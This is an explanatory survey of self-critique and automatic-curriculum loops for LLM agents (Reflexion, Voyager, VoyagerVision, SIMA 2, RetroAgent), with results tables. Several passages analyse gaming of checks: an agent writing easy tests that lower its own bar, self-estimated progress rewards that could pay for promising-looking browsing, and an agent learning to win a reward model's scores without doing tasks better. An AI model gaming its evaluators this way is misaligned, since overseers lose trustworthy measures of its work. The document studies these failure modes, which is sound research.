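Shinn and colleagues give an example from ALFWorld, a collection of household tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The agent must examine a mug with the desk lamp in a room that includes a bed, two desks, six drawers and six shelves.

On the first attempt, the agent searches the drawers for a mug. It eventually reaches desk 1, which holds a mug and a desk lamp, and picks up the mug. The model then lists places where a lamp might be, with desk 1 at the top. The command to go to desk 1 has no effect, presumably because the agent is already there. The agent moves on to desk 2, where it sees an alarm clock, a bowl, another mug and two pencils. The model nevertheless writes that it has found a desk lamp and tries twice to use it, but nothing happens and the attempt fails.

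In the lesson, the model wrote that it should have looked for the lamp first and then the mug. It noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and planned to find it there next time before looking for the mug. On the second attempt, the agent went to desk 1, took the mug, turned on the lamp and finished in three actions.

The agent's mistake was to leave the lamp when it was standing next to it with the mug in its hand. Shinn and colleagues take this as a case where the agent recognised that it had searched in the wrong order, but on the second attempt it still plans to take the mug first and the lamp second, and does so. The other half of the lesson, the lamp's location, most likely helped. It was useful only because the scaffold resets the same room, with the lamp in the same place. In a different room, the lesson would have offered little besides its bad advice about the order.

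So a lesson can have a false diagnosis and still lead to a better plan. The content of the new subgoal, going straight to desk 1, came from the environment through the recorded history, and the model picked that fact out of a long trajectory. Deleting one sentence or the other from the lesson would test this.

### The results of 2023

An ALFWorld room signals when a task is complete, but not when an agent wandering around it has failed. Shinn and colleagues therefore had the scaffold stop an attempt if the agent repeated an action and got the same response for more than 3 cycles, or took more than 30 actions. The model then wrote a lesson, and the scaffold reset the room. With this rule and GPT-3 as the model, the agent solved 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. A comparison agent that got the same resets but no lessons stopped improving between the sixth and seventh rounds and ended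 about 22 percentage points lower.

The builder wrote the limit of 30 actions, based on a judgment about how long a household task should take. In a larger house, a sensible search might need 40 actions, and the model would then have to explain slow progress as if it were a failure.

A second experiment used 100 questions from HotPotQA, a dataset whose questions require information from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers supplied the correct background text to test reasoning separately from searching. When the agent tried a question again, one version had its most recent attempt in the prompt, and the other also had a lesson it had written from that attempt. The lesson raised accuracy by 8 points, which is only eight questions. Since both versions had the last attempt, the gain came from putting the lesson into words.

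Reflexion solved 91% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, compared with 80% for GPT-4 in a single attempt. For each problem, the model writes up to six tests from the description, and the scaffold runs the program against them. Shinn and colleagues also tested Reflexion with each part removed, using 50 hard problems translated into Rust.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
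| GPT-4, one attempt | 60% |
| Lessons without tests | 52% |
| Tests without lessons | 60% |
| Tests and lessons | 68% |

Each 8-point gap is a difference of four problems, so these results are suggestive at best. But the paper's explanation for the second row is convincing. Without tests, the agent cannot tell when a program is already correct, so it keeps editing and breaks it.

Self-critique can also fail when the model's tests miss errors. On MBPP, another set of Python exercises, Reflexion scored 77%, below the 80% GPT-4 scored on its own. MBPP programs that passed all of the model's tests were still wrong 16.3% of the time, against 1.4% on HumanEval, and the loop stopped without correcting them because they had passed. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the researchers ended the experiment after four rounds because the agent showed no sign of improving and its lessons were unhelpful.

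### What the loop can change, and what it can't

Reflexion can change the agent's plan, its account of what went wrong and the subgoals it pursues, but not the task, the Evaluator or the rule for stopping.

Suppose the model wrote, "Examining mugs is pointless, so next time I will tidy the desk." Nothing in the published design would keep this out of the memory, and the agent might spend the next attempt tidying. But the task would still be in the prompt, the attempt would count as a failure, and the scaffold would reset the room and prompt the model for another lesson. After three more lessons, the one about tidying would drop out of the memory.

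Programming is a partial exception, because the model supplies part of the Evaluator by writing the tests. If it writes easy tests, it lowers the standard for its own success, even if nobody decided that it should. The MBPP result looks like an accidental case of this. The researchers' tests still determine the final score, but an agent working in a company might have no tests except the ones it wrote.

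A broader assignment allows a wider range of plans. BabyAGI, from spring 2023, starts with an objective from the user. One model call carries out the first task on a list, another proposes new tasks based on the result, and a third orders the list. Auto-GPT, from the same season, takes a role and a few goals from the user, and has the model plan, criticise its plan and choose the next command. A task list like this can grow in directions the user never imagined, but the user's objective still goes back into the prompts, and each new task is meant to serve it.

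*SelfGoal* (Ruihan Yang and colleagues, 2024) arranges such subgoals in a tree whose root is the user's high-level goal, for example making the most profit in an auction. As the game proceeds, the scaffold has the model pick the subgoals that best suit the current situation and break them down into more specific ones. The scaffold discards new subgoals that are too similar to existing ones and adds the selected subgoals to the prompt for the next action. The researchers report that the tree improved their agents' play in competitive and cooperative games, including auctions and bargaining. An agent can thus acquire a subgoal like "save money for the later items" that depends on how the auction has gone so far, but the process has no step at which it could reject the goal of making a profit.

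### Can a model find its own mistakes?

All of these loops assume that a model can find what is wrong with its own work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that it mostly can't. They also asked why a model that can recognise the right answer on a second look didn't give that answer in the first place.

Huang and colleagues objected that earlier experiments, including Reflexion, had used an answer key to guide the correction. The scaffold checked each answer against the key and stopped as soon as it was right, so the model could never change a correct answer to a wrong one. They tested correction with and without the key, for up to two rounds, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life.

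| Model and test | First answer | Corrected with the key | Corrected twice without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

GPT-3.5 could have made most of the gain from 75.8% to 89.7% by guessing again at random, without any insight into its mistakes. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so four remain after a wrong answer. Picking two of those at random would find the right one half the time, which would raise the score to about 88%.

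Eliminating wrong options can't explain the gains on HotPotQA, because its answers are free text. Shinn and colleagues report that their comparison agents, which retried without lessons, never solved a question they had failed the first time. But the gains there also depend on the answer key. In Huang and colleagues' test on the same 100 questions, GPT-4's score rose from 49% to 59% with the key and fell to 43% without it.

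Huang and colleagues also found a case where a model's apparent discovery of a flaw came largely from an instruction its builders had given late. In Self-Refine, another method from 2023, a model criticises and rewrites its own text. One test was to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't make clear that *all* the words had to appear, but the critique prompt asked the model to look for missing ones. With those prompts, self-critique raised the share of words used from 53.0% to 61.1% in Huang and colleagues' replication. When they put the full requirement in the first prompt, the model used 81.8% of the words on its first attempt, and self-critique then reduced this to 75.1%.

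How much of this applies to Reflexion depends on the Evaluator. The HotPotQA result depended on an answer key, which an agent wouldn't have in practice. In ALFWorld, the agent relied on a completion signal and a simple rule, both of which a household robot could plausibly have. In programming, running the tests gave the model information it did not have when it wrote the program. Huang and colleagues recommend this kind of outside feedback. The Rust experiment, in which lessons without tests made results worse, is a small piece of evidence for their view.

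### Replies from 2026

The models in that debate are now old, and the blanket claim in the title has not held up. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models without any outside feedback and found gains on average in every benchmark. The largest were on SAT problems. A SAT problem might ask for values of A, B and C that make both "A or not B" and "B or C" true. Finding the values can be very hard when there are many such conditions, but checking a proposed answer only requires going through them one at a time. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%, and no model changed correct answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1% of the problems.

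This answers Huang's question, at least for problems of that type, because a model can be able to check an answer even when it fails to find one. Self-correction helps less when answers are harder to check. On Codenames, a word game in which a player gives clues to a partner, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, which lowered its score. Huang and colleagues had asked for self-correction to be compared with other methods that use the same amount of computation, but Stav and colleagues did not make that comparison. In Huang's tests, taking a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%, while having copies of the model debate each other scored 83.0%.

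A larger study shows why the results point in different directions. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, compared first and revised answers for 29 open-weight models on three benchmarks. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and benchmark, including 20 of 28 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are correct, $R$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $H$ the share of correct answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

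$$\Delta = (1-a)R - aH.$$

For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, $R$ was 35.0% and $H$ was 19.1%. The model started at only 17.4%, so it had few correct answers to lose, and it gained 25.5 points. With the same two rates, a model that started at 90% would *lose* nearly 14 points. Revision pays only when $a$ is below $R/(R+H)$, which is about 65% here. (A first score of 17.4% is far below what this model usually achieves on GSM8K. The second pass may have repaired unfinished or badly formatted answers more than bad reasoning.)

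Zhang also gave eleven models five different instructions to revise the same first answers on BoolQ. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it least, and the ones that pushed harder for a change of answer led models to change more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones. A self-critique therefore depends partly on how strongly the builders hint that there is something to criticise. Reflexion prompts the model for a lesson after a failed score, which is a very strong hint. The hint helps if the score is right, but if the score is wrong, the model looks for a mistake that isn't there.

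Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, tested Reflexion with six models on requests that involve several household devices. It scored lower than a plain prompt for five of the models, but for the four stronger models the differences were under 3 points in either direction, with a margin of error of up to 6.2 points. On 25 tests of recovery from faults such as power cuts, Reflexion scored higher for three models and lower for three, but the differences were much smaller than the uncertainties.

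Unlike the original, their version has no fresh attempts, and a model call checks the trajectory after every action. In their published pseudocode, the score is a running product of zeros and ones, so after one failed check it stays at zero and every later action triggers another reflection. The repeated reflection may have hurt the agent as much as anything in Shinn's design.

### When lessons go into the model

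Reflexion's lessons disappear with its memory. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, reflection also supplies part of the reward for reinforcement learning, so it changes the parameters. After each attempt, the model writes a lesson, a verdict on whether the attempt succeeded, and an estimate $\phi$ of the share of subtasks it completed. The scaffold stores the lesson for similar tasks and turns the estimate into an extra reward:

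$$R^{\text{int}} = \max(0,\ \phi - \Phi).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the agent's best average success rate on that task so far. In WebShop, for example, the subtasks are searching, applying filters, selecting an item and buying it. Suppose an agent completes the first three but buys nothing, so $\phi$ is 0.75. If its best success rate is 0.5, the failed attempt earns an extra reward of 0.25, but the same attempt earns nothing extra once that rate reaches 0.8.

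With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised success on WebShop from 66.9% under ordinary reinforcement learning to 82.3%, and on ALFWorld from 77.3% to 95.6%. Training for those results also rewarded the model for correct verdicts. Without that reward, success was 78.9% on WebShop and 91.7% on ALFWorld. Reflexion reached 28.8% and 42.7% in the same comparison.

When the researchers stopped putting stored lessons into the trained agent's prompts, WebShop success fell only from 82.3% to 77.1%. Much of the benefit had moved into the model's parameters. This complicates the test of changing one input at a time, because recorded history and training are no longer separate. Deleting the log would remove the lessons from the prompt but not their effects on the model, and one could easily credit "training" with habits that the agent formed in its own attempts.

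RetroAgent comes closer than Reflexion to letting the loop change its own goal, because training rewards the agent for progress as the agent itself estimates it. If those estimates are too generous, training could reward it for browsing that looks promising but never leads to a purchase. Self-assessment can indeed get worse during training. In the version that wasn't trained to give correct verdicts, the model's self-assessments became steadily less accurate as its play improved. But the builders' prompts name the subtasks and define success, the threshold $\Phi$ comes from actual successes, and the agent is still rewarded for completing the task. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the listed subtasks include a "systematic approach", which the model is to mark as complete if the moves show clear intent. The agent is therefore rewarded for meeting the builders' idea of good play.

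In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) train agents more directly to recover from failure. They had AI agents build 557 software environments with tasks and automatic checks, and made the environments' tools fail in ways drawn from real error messages. Nine models attempted the tasks. Another model compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and extracted 1,170 recovery rules, each linking a bad pattern of behaviour to a correction.

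To teach these rules, the scaffold returns to the moment just before a mistake, adds the relevant rule to the prompt and lets the model continue. If the continuation passes the automatic check, the scaffold deletes the rule from the prompt and saves the result as a training example, so the model learns to produce the correction without seeing the rule. Other examples restart the task from the beginning, or include a message from a simulated user who points out the mistake. A second stage uses reinforcement learning in which some of the tools fail. Dong and colleagues report that their 8-billion-parameter model outperformed other methods at that scale on five tool-use benchmarks.

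"Self-critique" is a slightly odd name for this, since a separate model wrote the rules, partly from the failures of other models. Someone watching the finished agent would see it notice an error and change its plan with no lesson in its prompt, and might well take this for the agent's own initiative. The learner has even less influence over the goal in Agent-Reflex than in RetroAgent. The builders' pipeline supplies the tasks and checks, only continuations that pass the checks become training examples, and the simulated user's corrections teach the agent to return to what the user wanted.

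## How an automatic curriculum proposes the next task

In Reflexion and similar methods, people supply the task and the loop only finds new ways of attempting it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *VOYAGER*, built an agent, Voyager, whose loop also supplies the tasks. Voyager plays Minecraft, a game in which players explore a world made of blocks, dig up materials and turn them into tools, armour and buildings. Minecraft has no story to finish, so an agent needs another source of tasks. It has a *tech tree*, an order in which tools become available. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone pickaxe can mine iron, and an iron pickaxe can mine diamonds.

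Voyager's builders gave it an overall goal but no list of tasks. GPT-4 proposes each task and also writes the program that carries it out. The model works from text alone, because the version available to Wang and colleagues did not accept images. Its parameters stay fixed.

### One pass through the loop

Wang and colleagues print the algorithm as pseudocode. One pass through it goes like this:

1. The scaffold reads the agent's state (what it carries, what is nearby and so on) and the lists of tasks it has completed and failed.
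2. It puts these into a prompt, and GPT-4 proposes the next task, such as "Craft 1 stone pickaxe".
3. It searches the *skill library*, a store of programs that worked before, for the five most relevant to the task.
4. GPT-4 writes a program for the task, with those five programs in its prompt.
5. The scaffold runs the program in the game and collects any messages and errors.
6. Another GPT-4 call, the *critic*, receives the task and the agent's new state. It returns a verdict and, after a failure, some advice.
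7. If the verdict is a failure, steps 3 to 6 repeat with the advice and errors in the prompt, for up to four rounds in all. After a success, the scaffold stores the program as a new skill and adds the task to the completed list. After four failures, it adds the task to the failed list. Then it returns to step 1.

Voyager's retries resemble Reflexion's, with the critic acting as the Evaluator and its advice replacing the lesson. But Reflexion's scaffold resets the environment before setting the same task again, while Voyager's leaves the world as it is and eventually moves on to another task.

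The scaffold finds relevant skills by comparing vectors, much as Smallville's does for memories. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes a short description of every stored program. For each new task, GPT-3.5 also writes a general suggestion, which the scaffold combines with feedback from the game to form the query. The published examples include programs for catching five fish, filling a bucket with water and smelting five pieces of raw iron.

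These skills also helped with tasks that people assigned. Wang and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, moved it to a new world and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. Voyager completed each task in all three attempts, taking about 19 rounds on average. A version without the skill library failed once in twelve attempts and needed about 30 rounds when it succeeded.

The curriculum prompt does not list the skills, so they influence later proposals only indirectly. When a program works, its task joins the completed list and the agent usually has something new in its inventory.

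The critic can wrongly pass or fail a task because it receives the agent's final state rather than a record of what happened. One worked example in its prompt counts rotten flesh in the inventory as proof that the agent has killed a zombie, so an agent still carrying flesh from an earlier zombie could presumably pass without a fight. Wang and colleagues report the opposite mistake with spiders, where the critic sometimes did not recognise string in the inventory as a sign of victory. After four such verdicts, the scaffold would list killing a spider under "Failed tasks that are too hard", and GPT-4 would use that list when proposing the next task. The agent might then avoid spiders that it can beat.

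### What the builders wrote into the curriculum prompt

The prompt in step 2 first describes the model as a helpful assistant that tells "me" the next thing to do in Minecraft. This "me" is a fictional player whose aims serve as Voyager's standing objective. The player wants above all to "discover as many diverse things as possible", and also to complete a wide variety of tasks and become the best player in the world. The builders cast GPT-4 as the player's mentor, so the goals it writes are nominally for the player rather than for itself.

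Eight numbered rules follow. The next task should not be too hard for the player's present resources and skills. It should also be "novel and interesting", meaning that the player should look for rare resources, make better equipment and not do the same thing over and over. Wang and colleagues describe the curriculum as "driven by curiosity", but that curiosity comes at least partly from a rule they wrote. They did not test whether GPT-4 would look for novelty without that rule.

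Another rule is that a task should be a single phrase such as "Mine [quantity] [block]". The other examples begin with craft, smelt, kill, cook and equip. The list ends in "etc.", and catching fish fits none of the six verbs, so GPT-4 evidently could go beyond them. Still, the rule limits the size of a goal. "Find out how far the desert extends" would be a reasonable aim for an explorer, but it is hard to express as a verb, a number and an object.

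Two of the rules are prohibitions. One bars the mentor from suggesting building or digging a shelter, even at night, because the player wants to explore and not stay in one place. This rule was probably added because GPT-4 had proposed shelters in earlier versions. Shelter is a sensible proposal, since monsters come out after dark and a player who dies normally drops everything. But the builders had removed much of that danger by having Voyager come back nearby with its inventory intact when it dies.

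The other ban covers placing, building, planting and trading. Wang and colleagues explain that the player's status alone is not enough to verify such tasks. Checking whether the agent has placed four torches, for example, requires looking at the screen. So the limits of the Evaluator, here the critic, restrict which goals the agent may have. The ban is wider than this reason requires, since a trade changes the inventory, which the critic can read. The critic's prompt also includes a worked example of checking a planted wheat seed from the list of nearby blocks. A separate prompt for background questions excludes building for a different reason, that it is too hard for the player.

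The prompt ends with a sample answer. Its reasoning is that the player should chop down a tree because the inventory is empty, and its task is "Obtain a wood log." A new agent also starts with an empty inventory, so the sample is a good answer to the first real call.

The builders also control how much of the world the model gets to read about. They reveal the state in stages, according to how many tasks the agent has completed:

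| Tasks completed | What the scaffold adds to the prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 | Equipment, position, nearby blocks, and basic items in the inventory such as logs, sticks, coal and pickaxes |
| 5 | Nearby creatures |
| 7 | The full inventory |
| 10 | The type of landscape, and other blocks seen recently |
| 15 | Health, hunger, time of day, and background questions with answers |

The schedule is meant to start the agent on basic skills and move on to more varied ones. If the agent is hungry and standing next to a pig when its second task is chosen, it can't get "Kill 1 pig" for that reason, because the prompt includes neither the hunger nor the pig. In the earlier notation, where the scaffold assembles the prompt as $x = s(B, H, E)$, this schedule is part of $s$. Builders can shape goals through what the scaffold leaves out as well as through what they write.

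GPT-3.5 writes the background questions in the last row and answers them, optionally using a Minecraft wiki. The builders' sample questions include how to obtain diamond ore and what a stone pickaxe can do that a wooden one can't. The advice GPT-4 receives before proposing a task therefore leans towards tools and ores.

Under the first rule, the mentor should go by the player's "current learning progress", but the scaffold doesn't calculate this. It gives GPT-4 the two lists of past tasks and lets the model judge. Two years earlier, in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Farhi and colleagues (2021) had chosen Minecraft tasks using measured changes in success rates.

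### Five tasks and their sources

The following run is invented, but its tasks fit the prompt. The agent's items in the fourth row come from a sample inventory that Wang and colleagues published.

| Tasks completed | Proposed task | Builder's text | Model's training | Recorded history | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Obtain a wood log | The sample answer | Wood is useful at the start | Nothing yet | Trees nearby |
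| 1 | Craft 1 crafting table | The form of the task | Most tools require a crafting table | Wood is already on the completed list | One log in the inventory |
| 5 | Kill 1 sheep | The schedule now reveals creatures | Sheep provide wool and meat | No hunting so far | A sheep nearby |
| 9 | Smelt 4 raw iron | The request for better equipment | How to turn raw iron into ingots | The agent has mined iron and made a furnace | 4 raw iron, 1 coal and a furnace in the inventory |
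| 15 | Cook 1 mutton | The ban on shelters | Cooked meat is better food | The sheep is on the completed list | Midnight, low hunger bar, mutton in the inventory |

The first task needs hardly any input from the model, which could copy the sample answer. To test this, one could replace the sample with "Pick up some sand" and see whether new agents start by digging. The third task depends on timing, because the prompt would leave out the same sheep if the agent had completed four tasks instead of five. In the last row it is midnight, and an agent without the ban might well be told to build a shelter next.

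The fourth task is harder to analyze by changing one input at a time. Suppose a researcher deletes the list of completed tasks to remove the agent's history. The raw iron and the furnace are still in the inventory, so GPT-4 would very likely still propose smelting. In Voyager, the agent's history reaches the model through both the written record and the changes the agent has made to its world. To remove the effect of that history on this goal, the researcher would have to take away the iron too.

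### What three runs produced

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times, for 160 rounds of program-writing each. The agent collected 63, 58 and 67 different items, and thirty items appeared in all three runs. Many of the thirty belong to the early tech tree, which any player must work through to reach iron. But they also include a shield and a full suit of iron armour, which the tech tree doesn't require. These probably come from GPT-4's general knowledge of how people play and from the prompt, which includes instructions to seek better equipment and for the mentor to have the player wear any better armour it carries.

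The landscape explains some of the differences between the runs. In the first, the agent crossed a desert and a bamboo jungle and ended with cactus, bamboo and green dye, which players make from cactus. In the second, it crossed snowy land and ended with a snowball. Only the third run produced a diamond tool, a sword, at round 102.

For comparison, the researchers adapted ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT to Minecraft and told each to explore the world and get as many items as possible. In ReAct, the model alternates written reasoning with actions.

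| Agent | Different items in each of three runs |
|---|---|
| ReAct | 4, 4, 2 |
| Reflexion | 5, 5, 5 |
| AutoGPT | 11, 22, 25 |
| Voyager | 63, 58, 67 |

Wang and colleagues report that Voyager obtained 3.3 times as many items as AutoGPT, a gap large enough to be convincing even with three runs each. Their other headline figure, that Voyager made its first wooden tool 15.3 times faster, is much less reliable. It compares Voyager's 6 rounds with AutoGPT's average of 92, but that average has a spread of 72, and one of AutoGPT's three item lists contains no tools.

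Reflexion's result is the most informative about where goals come from. The researchers gave their version of Reflexion the same kinds of information about the game as Voyager, and the same critic, but no skill library or curriculum. It ended each run with things like dirt, sand and logs. Voyager without the skill library still made iron tools in all three runs, after 29 rounds on average, so the curriculum probably accounts for most of the gap. GPT-4 clearly had the knowledge to play the game, but a broad aim in the prompt did not get it very far until a separate call turned that aim into one concrete task at a time. This was in 2023, and a current model might well break up the aim without a separate call.

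### What happens without the curriculum or the critic

Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the automatic curriculum. In one version, the scaffold picked the next task at random from 101 items that Voyager had obtained. The number of different items the agent obtained fell by 93%, to only four or five. They explain that some tasks are too hard when attempted out of order. Most of the 101 items have prerequisites, so an agent that is assigned "diamond sword" when it has nothing will waste four rounds.

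This shows that order matters a great deal in Minecraft, but not that GPT-4 chooses well among the tasks that are possible at a given moment. To test that, the researchers could have included an agent that was given random tasks from those within its reach. If that agent had collected 50 items, the tech tree would explain most of the curriculum's success, and GPT-4's contribution would be its knowledge of the recipes.

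A curriculum written by hand also did worse than the automatic one, but this comparison is unfair for a different reason. The hand-made list has ten steps, from mining three logs to mining one diamond, and the researchers scored it by how many different items the agent collected. Following it to the end yields about a dozen kinds of item, plus whatever else the agent collects on the way. Someone asked to write a list for collecting many kinds of item would have written a different one. Wang and colleagues make a good argument, though, that no fixed list can take the agent's situation into account. An agent that starts in a desert, for example, would do better to gather sand and cactus before it looks for iron.

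Removing the critic lowered the number of items by 73%. The scaffold relies on the critic to detect when a task is finished. Without it, the agent spent four rounds on every task, including those it had completed in the first, so it could attempt only 40 tasks in 160 rounds. Some of the drop therefore comes from wasted rounds, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of losing the critic's advice.

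In a further test, the researchers used GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 to write the programs but kept GPT-4 for the curriculum and the critic. The full version obtained 5.7 times as many items as this one. The figure therefore measures the model's ability to carry out tasks and does not show whether a differently trained model would have proposed different ones.

### A sword that did not exist

GPT-4 occasionally proposed that the agent craft a "copper sword" or a "copper chestplate", neither of which existed in the game. The agent had copper ingots in all three runs, and the prompt asks for better equipment. The game had swords of wood, stone, iron, gold and diamond, so anyone who knew the general pattern but not the exact list might expect a copper one too. The environment supplied the copper and the builders asked for better equipment, but the idea of a copper sword must have come from the model's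 training, because the game had none.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 writes a program to make an "acacia axe", gets an error message that there is no such item, and makes a wooden axe out of acacia planks instead. Rewriting the program works here because the mistake is in the program, but it can't help when the task itself is mistaken, as with the copper sword. After four rounds, the scaffold records that task as too hard, although no amount of practice would have made it possible.

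The error messages go to the call that writes the programs, while the curriculum prompt contains only the heading and the name of the failed task. GPT-4 might therefore treat the copper sword as a task to retry once the player has better skills, and the curriculum can propose failed tasks again. A third list, for things that don't exist, would easily fix this, but the builders would have to add it.

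### When the agent can see what it builds

Building was banned because there was no way to check the result. *VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) added one by using GPT-4o, which accepts images, and giving the curriculum, the program-writer and the critic a screenshot from the agent's point of view. The agent then began to set itself building tasks. In twelve runs of 50 rounds, it completed an average of 2.75 different structures per run and succeeded at 39% of its building tasks. The structures were simple, comparable to poles, walls and small pyramids.

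It would be natural to conclude that being able to see gave the agent new goals. But Smyth and Suglia also rewrote the curriculum prompt, and in their appendix they print the old and new versions:

| Part of the prompt | Voyager | VoyagerVision |
|---|---|---|
| Standing objective | Discover diverse things and accomplish diverse tasks | "build as many diverse things as possible" |
| Title to aim for | Best Minecraft player | Best Minecraft builder |
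| What counts as novel | Rare resources, better equipment, new discoveries | A small step forward from earlier structures |
| Building | Forbidden | Allowed, with at least 16 blocks of dirt ready as scaffolding |
| Sample task | Obtain a wood log | Create a pole of wooden planks, 3 blocks high |

Given that objective, it is unsurprising that the agent proposed buildings. The sample task may also have had a strong effect, since the agent's structures closely resembled it. Smyth and Suglia did not change the list of task forms, which still runs from "Mine" to "Equip" and has no form for building. The agent proposed building tasks anyway, which suggests that the list had never restricted GPT-4 much.

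They also ran a version with screenshots and almost the original prompt, including the ban on building. They measured only how quickly the agent gathered resources, and the screenshots made little difference. They did not test a version with screenshots that drops the ban but keeps the aim of discovering things. If that agent proposed buildings, we could attribute the idea to the model's training and credit the screenshots with making it practical.

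Screenshots allowed the critic to check building tasks. In a separate test, the researchers assigned five structures and let the agent attempt each one ten times. The critic approved 20 of the 50 attempts, and a manual check confirmed 18 of these. Both false approvals were for pyramids. Though imperfect, judging from a screenshot is good enough to tell the agent when it can move on from a pole.

The change of model had effects of its own. With nearly the original prompt and no screenshots, GPT-4o needed 11 rounds to make a wooden pickaxe, compared with 6 for the original Voyager, and it made an iron one in two runs out of three instead of all three. Smyth and Suglia point out that Wang's team had written the prompts for GPT-4. Their own "minimal" version for GPT-4o contains an extra rule that a crafting table should be one of the player's first goals. The original Voyager reached this goal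 without being told, presumably because GPT-4 knew from training that it would need one. The same goal can thus come from the model's training in one system and from the builder's text in the next. (The final prompt also assures GPT-4o that its ability to view images "is an absolute fact", most likely because the model had denied having it.)

### Who sets the tasks for SIMA 2

SIMA 2 is a more recent agent from Google DeepMind that plays many 3D games. It views the game's screen images and acts through keyboard and mouse commands, normally following a person's instructions. To let it improve in an unfamiliar game without a person, the SIMA Team (*SIMA 2*, 2025) uses three models. The first is the agent itself, a small version of Google's Gemini trained on gameplay. A second Gemini model, the *task setter*, proposes instructions that the agent could probably carry out from where it is. A third,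 the *reward model*, scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as a success. The team then trains the agent on the scored attempts.

The SIMA Team writes the standing objective into the task setter's prompt, and reports that changing this prompt readily changes which tasks the setter proposes. The setter can also use the agent's test results to steer it towards weak skills, or follow its performance during play and favour tasks on which it is likely to improve. In Voyager, GPT-4 also sees lists of successes and failures, but no test scores. The SIMA Team also defines success, since it adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of attempts. These instructions reward the agent for avoiding unnecessary actions as well as for completing the task, which would discourage it from leaving the task to explore something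 else.

The SIMA Team writes that the agent can learn "autonomously", which is true in the sense that nobody has to think of each task or judge each attempt. But the acting model has no more control over the task than when a person gives the instructions, since it receives the task in words either way.

The team tested part of the process in ASKA, a Viking village game held out of the agent's training. The agent was given a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries and going to sleep in the shelter. Its average score across the tasks rose past 50 over several rounds of training. This result supports learning from Gemini's scores, although the agent may also have learned behavior that earns high scores without doing the tasks better. Because the tasks were fixed, the test doesn't show how well the task setter chooses them.

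When switched on, SIMA 2's task setter would make choices with a more lasting effect than those of Voyager's. Clearing Voyager's inventory and task list returns it to its starting state, except for its stored skills. In SIMA 2, the agent practises the tasks it is set, and training on that practice changes its parameters. If the builders told the setter to favour exploration for a month and then deleted that instruction, the agent would still keep the effects of that month's training.

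Before Gemini began proposing tasks, the agent had already learned to act on the kinds of goals that paid participants thought up. For part of the original training data, one person watched the game and gave live instructions while another played. For a later stage of training, the team placed participants at random points in the games and asked them to suggest tasks that a player could complete from there.

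## How goals are chosen by difficulty, novelty and progress

In Voyager, GPT-4 judged how hard a task would be. Other builders instead calculate a number from the learner's results and use it to choose which goals the learner practises. They can also use the number as a reward, so that training gradually changes the kind of task a model proposes.

### Learning progress

*Learning progress* is how much better a learner gets at a goal by practising it. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, define it with the probability $P_t(g)$ that the learner achieves goal $g$ after $t$ rounds of training. The progress from $k$ further rounds on that goal is

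$$LP(g) = P_{t+k}(g) - P_t(g).$$

Nobody can know this number before the practice happens, so most systems assume that the recent trend will continue and use $P_t(g) - P_{t-k}(g)$ instead. Many also take the absolute value, so that a goal the learner is forgetting gets more practice too.

Suppose a kitchen robot has three goals (the numbers are invented):

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Progress | Share of practice |
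|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the fridge | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 3% |
| Slice a potato | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 97% |
| Lift the fridge | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% |

The last column follows from picking each goal in proportion to the robot's progress on it. The robot slices potatoes because it is getting better at slicing them. Once it succeeds nearly every time, its progress falls towards zero and it moves on to other goals, without anybody changing the rule.

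Zero is the right score for lifting the fridge, but baking a cake would also score zero if the robot had never managed it, even if it could learn to bake next week. Builders usually deal with this by having the robot choose some goals at random. If it does so a fifth of the time, it spends 84% of its practice on slicing and 7% on lifting the fridge.

A fourth goal could be to guess the result of a coin toss. The robot would always succeed about half the time, however much it practised. A rule that favours goals of middling difficulty would keep choosing this goal, even though the robot's true learning progress on it is zero. Measured progress is less reliable than true progress. If the robot compares its success rate over the last ten guesses with its rate over the ten before, the two will differ by about 0.18 on average through luck alone, which is over half the potato's score.

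### A language model as the judge of interest

An agent can make excellent progress on a pointless goal. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly new patterns. A hand-written formula for novelty doesn't help much, because a learner can satisfy it with trivial variations. *OMNI* instead asks a language model what people would find interesting, on the theory that the model has absorbed this from human writing.

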